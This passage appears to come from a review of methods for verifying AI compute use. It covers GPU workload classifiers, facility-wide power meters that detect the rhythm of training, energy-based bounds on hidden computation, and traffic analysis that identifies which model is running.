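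The reconstruction may be partly at fault. It reached only 90.8% accuracy on the original data, and the two teams' recording equipment differed. Still, both teams used the same model of GPU and the same type of probe, so the result is a reason not to rely on a classifier developed elsewhere. It doesn't necessarily contradict Rahman and Tajdari, whose test changed the GPU but kept similar workloads, because new workloads may be harder for a classifier to handle than a new GPU.

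Kimpson also trained a classifier on the monitored GPU itself. It detected all 188 episodes too, but it raised three false alarms in the half-hour of decode, while the model fitted only to permitted work raised none. Three alarms are too few to show which method is better. The clearer advantage of recording only permitted work is that the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every disguise.

### One meter for a whole facility

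With a single meter, false alarms don't add up across thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that measures all the power entering a data centre. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls at the same rhythm.

The rhythm drifts as some chips slow down, so a detector that watches one frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues cut each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measure the strength of each frequency in every frame. A program then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

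score = (sum of log contrasts − frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

The log contrast measures how much stronger the chosen frequency is than the typical frequency in its frame. Subtracting the frequency steps favours a rhythm that drifts slowly over one that jumps around like random noise.

The program detected at least 96% of ordinary training and raised false alarms on 1% of permitted recordings. A suitable meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

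With 288 five-minute recordings a day, a 1% false alarm rate would give about three false alarms per facility each day. The team therefore combined the evidence over a whole day, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. The strongest disguise escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in small-scale tests, training an equally good model with it took 93% more computation.

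*How to Catch a GPU* is more pessimistic. It estimates that 10,000 advanced GPUs draw about 10 megawatts and argues that an outside observer could not identify a site this size as an AI facility from its power use. The results may differ because of what the meter measures, since a reading of the total load does not show a one-second rhythm. But the more hopeful result has not been tested on a real data centre, and the team had no measured inference traces to check the inference part of its simulation.

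Regular batches of inference, repetitive scientific computing and a GPU's own power management can produce a similar rhythm, according to Kimpson and colleagues. An inspector might learn to recognise some of these at a particular site, but would first need access to the hardware there.

### Amount, model, data and purpose

A limit on training computation concerns the amount of work as well as the kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings limit the amount only weakly. The energy a chip uses is roughly:

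energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

An outside meter measures total energy use, but the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the data, so the same reading can correspond to very different amounts of work.

From tests on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the team calculated how much hidden work meter readings might not rule out. In the worst case, this was 1.16 times the most work the chip could do in the same period using the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs some types of arithmetic faster than others. The calculation may be too pessimistic because it combines several worst cases, but the team demonstrated at least 0.41 in practice. With all the additional checks and assumptions the team considered, the bound fell to 0.059. One of those checks requires observing the chip's clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues say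 no inspector can yet do reliably.

The power experiments don't identify which model is running, but network traffic sometimes does. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) compared ten language models' answers to the same prompt and found timing patterns specific to each model, even though the traffic was encrypted. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such patterns identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, an average that counts every model equally. These results concern traffic between a user and an AI service. Such patterns may help an inspector recognise a familiar model, but a match wouldn't prove that the service was using a particular set of weights.

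The training data and the purpose are even harder to determine. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their counters reveal neither the data nor the weights, because operators would otherwise object to the monitoring. But it also means an inspector can't tell from the counters whether a model is being trained to translate novels or to write malware.

Kimpson's monitor couldn't show whether training had produced anything. One run did all the training calculations but discarded every update to the weights, and the monitor flagged the whole run. It was also in alarm for 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. This was correct, because an alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had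 a good reason to change the work. To find out, the inspector would have to ask for the code and records that the sensor was meant to make unnecessary.
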